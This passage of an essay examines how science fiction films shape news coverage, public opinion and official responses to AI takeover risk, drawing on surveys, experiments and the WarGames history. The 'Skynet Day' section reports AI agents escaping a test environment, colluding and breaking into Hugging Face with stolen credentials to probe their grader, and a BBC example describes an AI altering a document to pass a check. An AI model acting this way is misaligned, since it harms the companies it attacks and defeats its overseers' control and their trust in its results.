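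But a reference to fiction could also introduce a serious report. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) began by asking whether a computer takeover was "just the stuff of science fiction", then reported that philosophers and scientists thought the question deserved serious study. U.S. News & World Report had asked Wiener much the same question about half a century earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess “Terminator” Threat* (2012) has a sillier headline than its text, which treats the likelihood of such a threat as a question for the centre to answer.

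The technology site *The Register* mixed joking and serious tones. Its headline said Cambridge "boffins" feared the "RISE of the MACHINES", and its first sentence named the Terminator and HAL. But the article also distinguished evil AI from AI that is "just misguidedly deadly", and said that "actual real scientists" had theorised about the danger.

*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the *Register* article. A commenter made a rough count of film references in 16 news stories linked in the discussion. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, and 11 mentioned the Terminator in their text. Only one, in *New Scientist*, had no Terminator picture and no reference to HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger. Google News listed 119 sources at the time, so the 16 stories are a small group that forum members happened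 to choose. They show that film references were common, but the commenter didn't separate mocking references from serious ones.

Roboticists also used pictures of the Terminator. Waibel (2012) put one on *Robot uprising risk to be studied*, his short notice about the BBC story for Robohub, a robotics website he had co-founded.

A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, suggests how pictures of the Terminator could discredit the study of AI risk even if no journalist meant to mock anyone. According to the post, most people use a "silliness heuristic", judging from surface features whether a message deserves any thought. A silly picture also makes a sensible claim beside it look silly. Journalists choose the Terminator because everyone recognises it, even when researchers have explained that the real threat is quite different. Other journalists copy them, and the coverage leads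 readers, including future journalists, to see the study of AI risk as a job for "boffins pondering terminators".

This is a plausible explanation, but the post doesn't test it. The publicity also had advantages for people who wanted to spread the warning. A project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who wasn't officially involved with the Cambridge centre, said in the LessWrong discussion that the centre had run a deliberate media campaign, and that getting the term "existential risk" into circulation was good in itself. Another participant thought film references gave people an easy starting point. That person's conversations tended to start with the Terminator, move on to drones and Skynet, and eventually reach general AI. Readers could stop wherever they felt comfortable, so many presumably never got past the Terminator.

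### From Hawking and Musk to ChatGPT

When Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced their fears in 2014 and 2015, some newspapers reported them without mentioning science fiction films. A 2014 *Guardian* headline, which Fast and Horvitz cite, gave Musk's view that AI is "our biggest existential threat". A 2015 *New York Times* article explained that people like Musk and Hawking worried partly because new machines could make decisions like humans but "don't have morality and likely never will". That is only part of the takeover argument, but it is a sober attempt to explain the worry. "Doomsday" was also among the *New York Times* keywords most closely linked with AI between 2010 and 2015.

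In the same period, Eden complained that press articles attributed film plots to writers who had disowned them. Both kinds of article existed, but a handful of quotations is too few to show which was more common.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought far more coverage. An opinion writer in the Taipei Times (2023) complained that the new chatbots had "fueled hysteria" about a "Skynet scenario", in which AI becomes sentient and turns against people. The writer accepted that the dangers might be new and noteworthy, but traced the anxiety to old stories such as the sorcerer's apprentice. Wiener had used the same story in 1960 to explain why he was worried.

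A month later, the novelist Stephen Marche told *Guardian* readers that the apocalypse wasn't coming. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a dissertation on British news coverage, describes his article in detail. Marche called talk of human extinction "silly" and "a distraction", and likened the fear to a religious belief based more on popular culture than on evidence. He used *Star Trek* as a good model for thinking about AI and *Terminator 2* as a bad one. He also argued that predictions of doom were advertising that helped technology companies win credibility and investment. That argument doesn't depend on films, but it doesn't show that the predictions are false either, because a company can also profit from a true warning.

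That spring, researchers and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to nuclear war. The BBC's *AI threats* quotes a British television presenter who told one of the researchers who had warned of the danger, "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet". He was admitting that he had no experience of the subject, and he didn't offer the films as a reason to disbelieve his guest. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had itself used Pixar's *WALL-E*, in which robots do everything for helpless humans, to explain how people might become completely dependent on machines.

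The BBC article pairs each danger on the center's list with a film. It reassures readers that they are "a very long way from Skynet" and compares existing AI to the shipboard computer in *Star Trek*, which could list the crew but not replace them or fire the torpedoes. Its best comparison is with HAL in *2001*. The BBC wrote that HAL arguably did as he was told by preserving the mission, but not in the way anyone expected. The article's modern equivalent is an AI that is told to make its answer match a text document and might change the document to an easier answer. This gave general readers a good account of a misaligned goal in a few sentences, and the film made it easier to follow.

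### How common are robot pictures?

People who complain about pictures of AI usually object to images of robots in general. Better Images of AI (2023), a guide to illustrating the subject, lists the Terminator among the stock images that dominate public communication about AI, along with glowing brains and Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot hand. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* points out that most of the articles under these pictures are about finding patterns in data. AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* includes an article about AI for small and medium-sized businesses illustrated with R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot. An editor who picks that picture is probably not trying to say anything about takeover.

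The claim that robots dominate AI images is less certain than these complaints suggest. Lock, in *The robot or the brain?*, described the evidence as anecdotal and noted a lack of content analyses. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) later coded 818 images from articles that six German print publications ran in 2019 and in 2022–23. It found that the dominant subject was human figures, not robots, and that there was no pronounced gap between how the pictures and the texts represented AI. Websites that rely on cheap stock images may use robots more often than German newspapers and magazines do, but a coded sample is still better evidence than anecdotes.

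### Is the coverage mostly hostile?

Some people in the field blame the press, and the Terminator in particular, for public fear of AI. Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and tested one part of it, the assumption that coverage is negative. They ran Google's sentiment software, which scores text as positive or negative, on news from 1956 to 2018, and the evidence didn't support the assumption. Fast and Horvitz had already found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, point out that both studies drew on the *New York Times*, so the two results aren't fully independent.

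Studies of other publications have mostly found similar results. In *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, 78 of 90 newspaper articles about AI in health were positive and only four were negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* reports on 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3% were positive and 5.1% were negative. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies were cautious in tone and gave more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures.

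Nielsen thinks the usual fault in AI coverage is credulity, as he writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. As director of Oxford's Reuters Institute, he had heard technologists complain in private about "killer robots" coverage, and he accepted that some articles carry Terminator stills. But when his institute examined British coverage in 2018, it found that nearly 60% of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry.

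Some evidence points the other way. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 AI headlines and emphasised that alarmist language contributes to negative perceptions. Roe and Perkins, whose work Horváthová summarises, studied British headlines from the first five months of 2023 and found that "impending danger" was the most common theme, with 248 headlines, or 37%. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development was published during those months, so they probably weren't typical.

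Horváthová covered nearly the same period, the six months after ChatGPT's release. Her keyword search produced 423 articles, which she narrowed to 196 relevant ones from 33 British newspapers. Most mentioned existential risk only in passing. She read five closely, analysing their language, their sources and the interests they served. She concluded that the coverage was sensational and blurred the line between fiction and what AI could do, but that science fiction was "not directly mentioned too often". In 2012, by contrast, nearly all the stories in the LessWrong count mentioned or showed a film. Horváthová doesn't give a figure for film references, however, and she says she began the project opposed to the focus on distant apocalypse.

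None of these studies measures ridicule, and sentiment is a poor substitute for it. A cheerful joke about killer robots could score as positive even though it makes the danger look silly, and a sober explanation of the same danger could score as negative. They also don't report how often stories about takeover carry a picture from a film. Newspapers could cover AI favorably in thousands of articles about products and hospitals and still use a picture of the Terminator whenever somebody mentioned losing control of AI. The LessWrong commenter did count film pictures, but in only 16 stories about one announcement.

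### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

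The Associated Press had covered the break-in before METR published its findings, in an article that WTOP (2026) republished. It introduced "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July 2026. The agency wrote that Skynet had been "solidly science fiction" in 1984 but now looked "more like a forecast". It compared the escape to HAL reading the astronauts' lips and to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* working out how to open a door. It also quoted Logan Graham, who leads an Anthropic team that tests AI for dangerous abilities, as calling the event "the first true AI safety incident".

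Yet the article also said that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". The agency gave a similar answer, "Not quite", to an earlier joke by a Reddit user that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. The joke followed reports that Israel used a system called Lavender to rank people from 0 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants.

The comparison with Skynet is exciting but inexact. In the agency's summary, Skynet attacks to preserve itself, whereas METR's agents seem to have been trying to find out how their work would be graded. The WOPR in *WarGames* is a closer match because it is only trying to win a game, but the article doesn't mention it.

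*The Next Web* used the Terminator in 2012 to make a warning sound hard to believe, while the Associated Press used Skynet to make a real event more alarming. This doesn't prove that journalists in general have moved from dismissal to alarm, since one article is too small a sample and Hui was already using science fiction to introduce a serious warning in 2012. Journalists also have a commercial reason to sound alarmed. Ryan Heath, then a reporter at Axios, said in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that it "in no way surprises me that the negative scenario gets more clicks".

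Now that AI agents have escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, journalists can no longer dismiss that kind of attack as science fiction. But a break-in falls far short of lasting control over humanity, and a sceptical reporter can still reasonably ask how a machine would get from one to the other.

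## What do surveys and experiments say about the films' effect on opinion?

Surveys and experiments give little support to the idea that films made the general public dismiss takeover concern. People who watch a lot of science fiction tend to be more worried about robots and AI, and reminding people of killer robots hardly changes the average opinion. But none of the main experiments showed people a reference to a film and then asked whether they believed in a takeover. Researchers have also barely studied the scientists and officials whose dismissal matters most.

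### Who has seen the films?

Most Americans have seen at least one film about dangerous AI. Kelley and colleagues report that in CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), only 19% of respondents said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The poll didn't measure whether viewers found the films' plots believable. Morning Consult (2023) asked adults whether they had a favourable opinion of *M3GAN*, *Ex Machina*, *Her* and other films about AI, but that didn't measure it either, since someone can love a film and think its plot is nonsense.

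People also say they learn about AI from films. In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and asked those who had heard of AI where they had learned about it in the past 12 months. Of those, 40% named films or TV shows, compared with 45% who named social media, 42% who named TV reports and commentaries, and only 13% who named using products that contain AI.

Kelley and colleagues also asked what feelings came to mind at the phrase "artificial intelligence", and some respondents named Skynet or the Terminator. One American treated fiction as evidence of danger, complaining that in films and science fiction it "ALWAYS ends badly". An Australian joked about takeover, writing "Machines taking over humans!!" with a smiley, then "on a serious note" praised computers that recognise faces. Films could make takeover seem either a real danger or a joke, but two answers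 can't show which effect is more common.

People seldom name a film unprompted when they describe AI. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, two named *The Terminator*, and nobody named *2001*. Cave and colleagues rightly thought these mentions were too few to draw conclusions from, and people can absorb an idea from a film without remembering where they got it.

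### Do people believe that machines could take over?

In the same survey, Cave and colleagues measured fear and belief separately. They showed respondents eight statements about what AI might do, in random order, and asked them to rate each from 1 to 10, first for whether it made them concerned or excited and then for whether it was likely to come true. The statement closest to takeover was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". The table compares it with three other statements, counting only ratings near the ends of the scales.

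| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

The British public evidently didn't reject ideas just because they sounded like something from a film. Nearly twice as many respondents thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people as thought it unlikely. Living forever and turning into a machine are also familiar from science fiction, but more respondents called those unlikely than likely.

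The wording makes this result weaker than it looks. A computer could become "more powerful than us" without taking control, and a respondent might have been thinking of a chess program. In addition, more than half of the respondents called the idea neither likely nor unlikely.

In Cave and colleagues' survey, people with less education and lower incomes were less aware of the idea of machine takeover than better-off respondents (39% against 47%). This surprised the researchers, because British tabloids often illustrate stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator. The result is a small reason to doubt that such pictures teach readers much about takeover, though the survey didn't ask which newspapers people read.

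### Are science fiction viewers more afraid?

Cave and colleagues didn't ask respondents which films they had seen, so they couldn't compare viewers with everyone else. Liang and Lee made a similar comparison with American survey data in 2017 and found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. A 2020 University of Delaware survey also found that science fiction was one of many factors in Americans' views of AI.

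These results are correlations, so they can't show that the films caused the fear. People who already worry about machines may choose to watch films about them. Something else, such as a strong interest in technology, could also cause both the viewing and the fear.

A made-up example shows how viewers of science fiction could fear AI more than non-viewers even if the films had no effect. Suppose half the population follows technology closely. In that half, 60% watch science fiction and 40% fear AI. In the other half, 20% watch it and 20% fear AI. Suppose also that within each half, viewers and non-viewers are equally afraid. In a survey of the whole population, 35% of viewers would still fear AI, compared with 27% of non-viewers. Researchers can correct for interest in technology if they have measured it, but they can't correct for differences they haven't thought of.

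The positive correlation between watching the films and fear is some evidence against the view that films made the public complacent. But frightened viewers may still not believe that the danger is real.

### The "killer robots" experiments

Experiments can separate cause from correlation by randomly assigning what participants see. The most relevant ones are about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making each decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and critics have accused the campaigners of frightening the public with science fiction.

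Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans soon after the campaign began. She wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that she had asked how people felt about letting machines choose targets. Half of the respondents read a question in dry military language about weapons, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". She then asked whether they supported a ban campaign, which she called either the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. Any difference the wording made was within the survey's margin of error. Nearly 40% of respondents strongly opposed the weapons.

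A reader of the blog suggested that the phrase "killer robots" might bring the Terminator to mind and make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities, and that the label had little effect either way. This is perhaps the closest thing to a direct test of whether a science fiction label makes the public take a danger less seriously.

The test could have missed a small effect. With 500 people in each group and opinion split fairly evenly, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about six percentage points. The label may also frighten some people and make others laugh, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

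Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller study in 2018, which they summarised in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half were asked afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on opinion in the sample as a whole.

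Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that the reminder strengthened their opposition. The finding about the reminder is better evidence of cause, because the reminder was given at random. But it had this effect only on the most devoted fans, and a result from such a small group is more likely to be a fluke. The fans' greater opposition overall is another correlation, because people were not randomly assigned to watch science fiction.

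Young and Carpenter concluded that killer robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population, but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. It tested the effect of having just thought about the films, not of ever having seen them. If *The Terminator* had changed a respondent's mind in 1984, a question about it decades later might have had no further effect.

But other answers support their doubts about the films' influence. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and more described philosophical, moral or tactical fears. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition to the weapons was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military. These groups watch films too, but they have other sources of information about weapons.

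These results are hard to apply to fears of takeover, because opposing a weapon is an opinion about policy, not a forecast that machines will seize control. A soldier might oppose autonomous weapons because nobody would be accountable for their mistakes, and still find a takeover like Skynet's absurd.

### What happens when people read about extinction?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

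Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. Others read about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the February and June experiments, participants then rated how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems.

The headlines about extinction made people take existential risk slightly more seriously. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised the average rating by 0.28 points in February, or 7% of the scale's range, and by 0.25 points in June. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also used a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose by 0.31 points on that scale, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests they ran.

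The experiments found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In June, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was not statistically significant.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment suggests that a serious-looking warning of extinction can persuade people a little, which would be unlikely if films had taught the public to laugh off every such warning. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the style the same across the groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond when an editor puts a picture of a metal skull above the warning.

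Participants also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the next ten years, and a thoughtful person might consider extinction possible but unlikely in that time. The lower rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants dismissed existential risks or that films influenced their answers.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer other explanations for why warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and can't connect extinction with anything in their own lives. None of these explanations depends on films about AI. They also argue that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor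 mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say that the results support this view.

### What do the polls show?

Journalists sometimes use polls to suggest that films have influenced the public. KREM's *More Americans becoming afraid of artificial intelligence, poll finds* reports a 2019 poll by Scott Rasmussen in which 57% of 1,004 registered American voters said AI was a threat to the human race. The article remarks that AI can be scary, "especially if you have seen movies like 'The Terminator'". The 57% figure can't support that remark because it combines people who had seen the film with people who hadn't.

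It does suggest that decades of films about killer robots had not made the idea of AI as a threat to humanity seem ridiculous to most voters. But "threat" is vague. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might reasonably call AI a threat, and so might someone who expects extinction next year.

Quinnipiac University (2026) found in a March poll of American adults that trust in AI was low and that more people were concerned than excited about it. A slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. The reported concerns were about work, politics, the military and data centres, so the poll is better evidence of general unease than of belief in extinction. The poll also ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

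These polls used different questions and different samples, so the figures from 2019 and 2026 can't show whether belief in extinction rose. They suggest that the public doesn't see AI as harmless, but they don't measure the views of the people who write AI policy or decide which research to fund.

### Experts and officials

A few hundred scientists, officials and editors can do more than millions of filmgoers to keep concern about machine takeover off the agenda. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) makes the fullest argument that stories influence such people. It came out of four workshops with more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others. According to the report, politicians can absorb ideas from popular stories about AI themselves, or respond to the ideas that resonate with the public. It also claims that the Terminator series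 has shaped public perception of AI since 1984.

The report is mostly about films making people too hopeful or too fearful. It warns that false fears could lead to excessive regulation and distract from problems such as bias and loss of privacy. This concern is almost the opposite of the complaint that films made officials ignore a real danger. The workshops produced informed opinions rather than measurements, so the report is a good source of ideas to test but weak evidence that they are true.

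In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts complained that popular culture had polarised opinion about AI. They thought stories about superintelligence and existential risk were important but might distract from more pressing issues. One interviewee from the arts and humanities said the vivid scenarios in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark are easy to talk about but not necessarily the greatest risk. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against such distraction, at least among the general public.

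Yet experts sometimes use science fiction as a put-down. When Emma Hoes announced her results, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, which quotes her, calls the phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepts the finding. Matthew Green, a cryptography expert, divided people concerned with AI safety into those worried about biased content and those "who saw Terminator too many times".

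Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, quotes Green and replies that experts and ordinary people both draw on films because they judge new problems by the examples that come to mind most easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. There are very few historical examples of technology threatening everyone, so people use fictional ones. By this reasoning, films should make a takeover seem more likely. The "silliness heuristic" described on the Practical Ethics blog implies the opposite, and each could be true of different people.

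Some evidence suggests that experts have found science fiction embarrassing. According to a 2018 commentary published by ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, nearly all security researchers are science fiction fans but were long "fearful of not appearing sufficiently serious". The writer thought this was changing. This is one insider's impression, but it describes how films could keep people quiet without changing what they believed.

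Researchers who study how people use computers seem less reluctant to mention science fiction. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from the field's leading conference and found 83 that mentioned it. More than a third of these appeared from 2015 to 2017, the last three years of the search. One earlier paper took its title from HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors. But citing a film about a talking computer is less risky for a scientist's reputation than warning that such a computer might kill people.

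Other studies have asked experts or officials about AI without linking their answers to films. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated 15 short scenarios from a set of 71, which included AI considering humans a threat. Across the scenarios, experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. Films could have contributed to that gap by frightening the public, but so could the experts' knowledge of the technology or their stake in its success. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, and a similar survey could add a question about which films respondents had seen.

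For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed their events to explore how science fiction is related to real policy. But the campaigners had decided to act on a danger. To learn whether films lead people to dismiss such dangers, someone would also have to interview the officials who turned the campaigners away.

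### What would a decisive experiment look like?

Researchers could take one sober article that explains the argument for worrying about a machine takeover, and randomly assign readers to versions that differ only in how they refer to film. One group would see the article with a photograph of a data centre, and another would see it with a picture of the Terminator. A third would read an added sentence comparing the danger to Skynet. A fourth would read a quotation from a scientist who calls the idea science fiction, which would test dismissal by association directly. Another group could see a silly picture unrelated to films, to test whether any silly picture has the same effect.

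Afterwards, everyone would say separately how likely they think people are to lose control of AI, how worried they are, and whether governments should pay for research to prevent it. If films encourage dismissal, readers who saw the picture of the Terminator should think loss of control less likely and support research less, even if they are more afraid. The researchers should also check whether readers understood the argument, because someone who remembers only a killer robot may be rejecting a claim the article never made. They should ask people about their film viewing several weeks beforehand, since Young and Carpenter found that asking can affect fans' answers.

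The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people. Here *d* is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. A small effect of *d* = 0.2 requires about 390 people per group, and *d* = 0.1 requires about 1,570.

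Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 participants, so it is feasible to recruit enough members of the public. Recruiting 390 senior officials for each group would be much harder. Researchers could instead ask each official to judge several short proposals, some with a film reference and some without, and compare that official's answers. They could do the same with newspaper editors and scientists who review grant applications.

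Reminding people of a film in an experiment wouldn't show how growing up with it affected them. By 2016, about four in five Americans had seen at least one of the films on CBS's list, and the rest may differ from them in age or interests. Researchers could pay a random selection of people who haven't seen *The Terminator* to watch it, and the political science paper *It's the End of the World and They Know It* already reports experiments on dystopian fiction. But people today would watch the film after real AI agents had broken into a company's servers. It might have had a very different effect in 1984, when few people had used a computer that could answer them.

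## Can a film make officials take a danger seriously?

Officials can take a danger seriously even when it resembles the plot of a film. Hollywood has made films about hackers, asteroids and climate change as well as rebellious machines, and officials have not dismissed all of these dangers. In at least one case, a film led a president to ask about a danger that experts had been warning of for 16 years.

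### Reagan watches *WarGames*

*WarGames*, in which a student breaks into the computer that controls America's missiles, opened on 3 June 1983, and Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed the story in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), using interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan saw the film so early because he knew the family of Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, who arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. In MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker recalls serving hors d'oeuvres to the Reagans at his parents' dinner parties as a boy.

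The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail. Some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to look into it, and a week later he told Reagan, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

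Kaplan suggests a reason for the smiles other than dismissal by association. Three months earlier Reagan had called for laser weapons that could shoot down missiles in space, an idea widely considered nutty, and the lawmakers wondered what he was up to now.

Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and reasoned that those countries could someday do the same to the United States.

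He was also an old friend of Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. In 1967 Ware had written a paper warning that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and steal secret files. Years later, Lasker and his co-writer Walter Parkes asked him whether a hacker could really break into the computer at NORAD, the air defence command, by telephone. Ware, who had helped design that computer's software, said yes, because some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

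So Ware had informed both the film's writers and Latham, the official who confirmed that their plot was plausible. Latham's answer was therefore less independent than it first appears, but the NSA's own break-ins were solid evidence that such attacks could succeed.

### The question that officials answered

In *WarGames*, an outsider gets into a military computer, and a machine with control of nuclear missiles treats a game as a war. When Reagan asked whether it could really happen, he could have meant either danger. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan asked the same thing, and he took her to mean a computer malfunction that nearly caused a nuclear disaster. But the former NSA analyst who received the president's question answered it as a question about break-ins.

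Every major American news organisation asked officials whether the "WarGames Scenario" could happen, according to the historian Stephanie Schulte, quoted in Mandel's *Is this a game, or is it real?* (2021). The Air Force said "absolutely not" and the studio said maybe, according to a *Tucson Citizen* review reprinted in Click Americana's *WarGames movie*. General Thomas Brandt of NORAD told ABC News that people, not computers, made decisions at NORAD.

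Brandt's answer was a reasonable reply to the fear that a machine might launch missiles by itself, but it did not show that intruders couldn't get in. Around the same time, Vessey privately told Reagan that the risk of intrusion was worse than Reagan thought.

People can also make a bad decision if a computer gives them false information. The U.S. Space Force describes a November 1979 software test at Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's headquarters in Colorado, that simulated a third world war and sent out hundreds of artificial messages about missile launches. Officers checked their radars and satellites and found no attack. The imaginary attack in *WarGames* causes a similar scare, so that part of the plot was less far-fetched than the Air Force's reply implied.

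### The directive of 1984

On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It warned that communications and computer systems were "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and similar attacks. It said that foreign nations were already using the necessary technology extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. The directive set up a steering group and a committee to improve security, and made the director of the NSA the national manager for the work. The public version, from which censors removed at least one paragraph, does not mention machines launching weapons.

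Kaplan says the directive resulted from Reagan's question to Vessey. An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), suggests that the film was only part of the reason for it. A CIA cover sheet dated 7 September 1983 describes the draft as a rewrite of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. A small working group had first met on 29 August to discuss a version prepared by the NSA. The sheet doesn't mention *WarGames* or Reagan's question.

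It does mention that the group had added computers, which "significantly" changed the directive's scope. Reagan's question could explain the addition, since the group met less than three months after he asked it. But there were other reasons to add computers in 1983. *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983), testimony that October from Congress's auditors at GAO, said the risk of losing data was growing because agencies kept more of it in automated systems. The film probably gave an overdue revision more urgency and a wider scope, but it is unlikely to be the only reason for the directive.

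Popular accounts also exaggerate what happened next. Under the directive, the government was only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" the private sector, though Kaplan writes that it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including those of businesses and private citizens. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, still objected to giving a foreign intelligence agency this domestic role, and got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive. MEL Magazine claims that privacy concerns prevented the new committee from forming, but the system was clearly operating two years after the directive, since the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) is the second in a numbered series of policies issued under it.

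### Computer crime in Congress

In September 1983, a House subcommittee began hearings on computer security, and its chairman, Dan Glickman, showed about four minutes of *WarGames*. The members also heard from Neal Patrick, a teenager from Milwaukee whose group had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. His testimony gave them evidence of real break-ins, so they didn't have to rely on the film.

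Congress passed its first law against hacking in 1984 and expanded it in 1986 as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that *WarGames* was a critical part of the debate. Hackcurio's *Hacker Depictions* reports that legislators screened the film while developing the 1986 act. In a report, a House committee praised the film for showing realistically how a personal computer could dial numbers automatically and gain access to other machines. But members of Congress had been introducing bills against computer crime since 1977, so the film helped an existing campaign by giving legislators an example everyone could follow.

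Officials did much less about the danger of giving a machine control of nuclear missiles. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that the military put more people in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but nothing in NSDD-145 supports that. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, didn't need the film to persuade him. He had already told the writers that he disliked the Defense Department's pressure to speed things up by taking people out of the loop. Lasker recalled that Hartinger mentioned false alarms and said he slept well because he was in charge.

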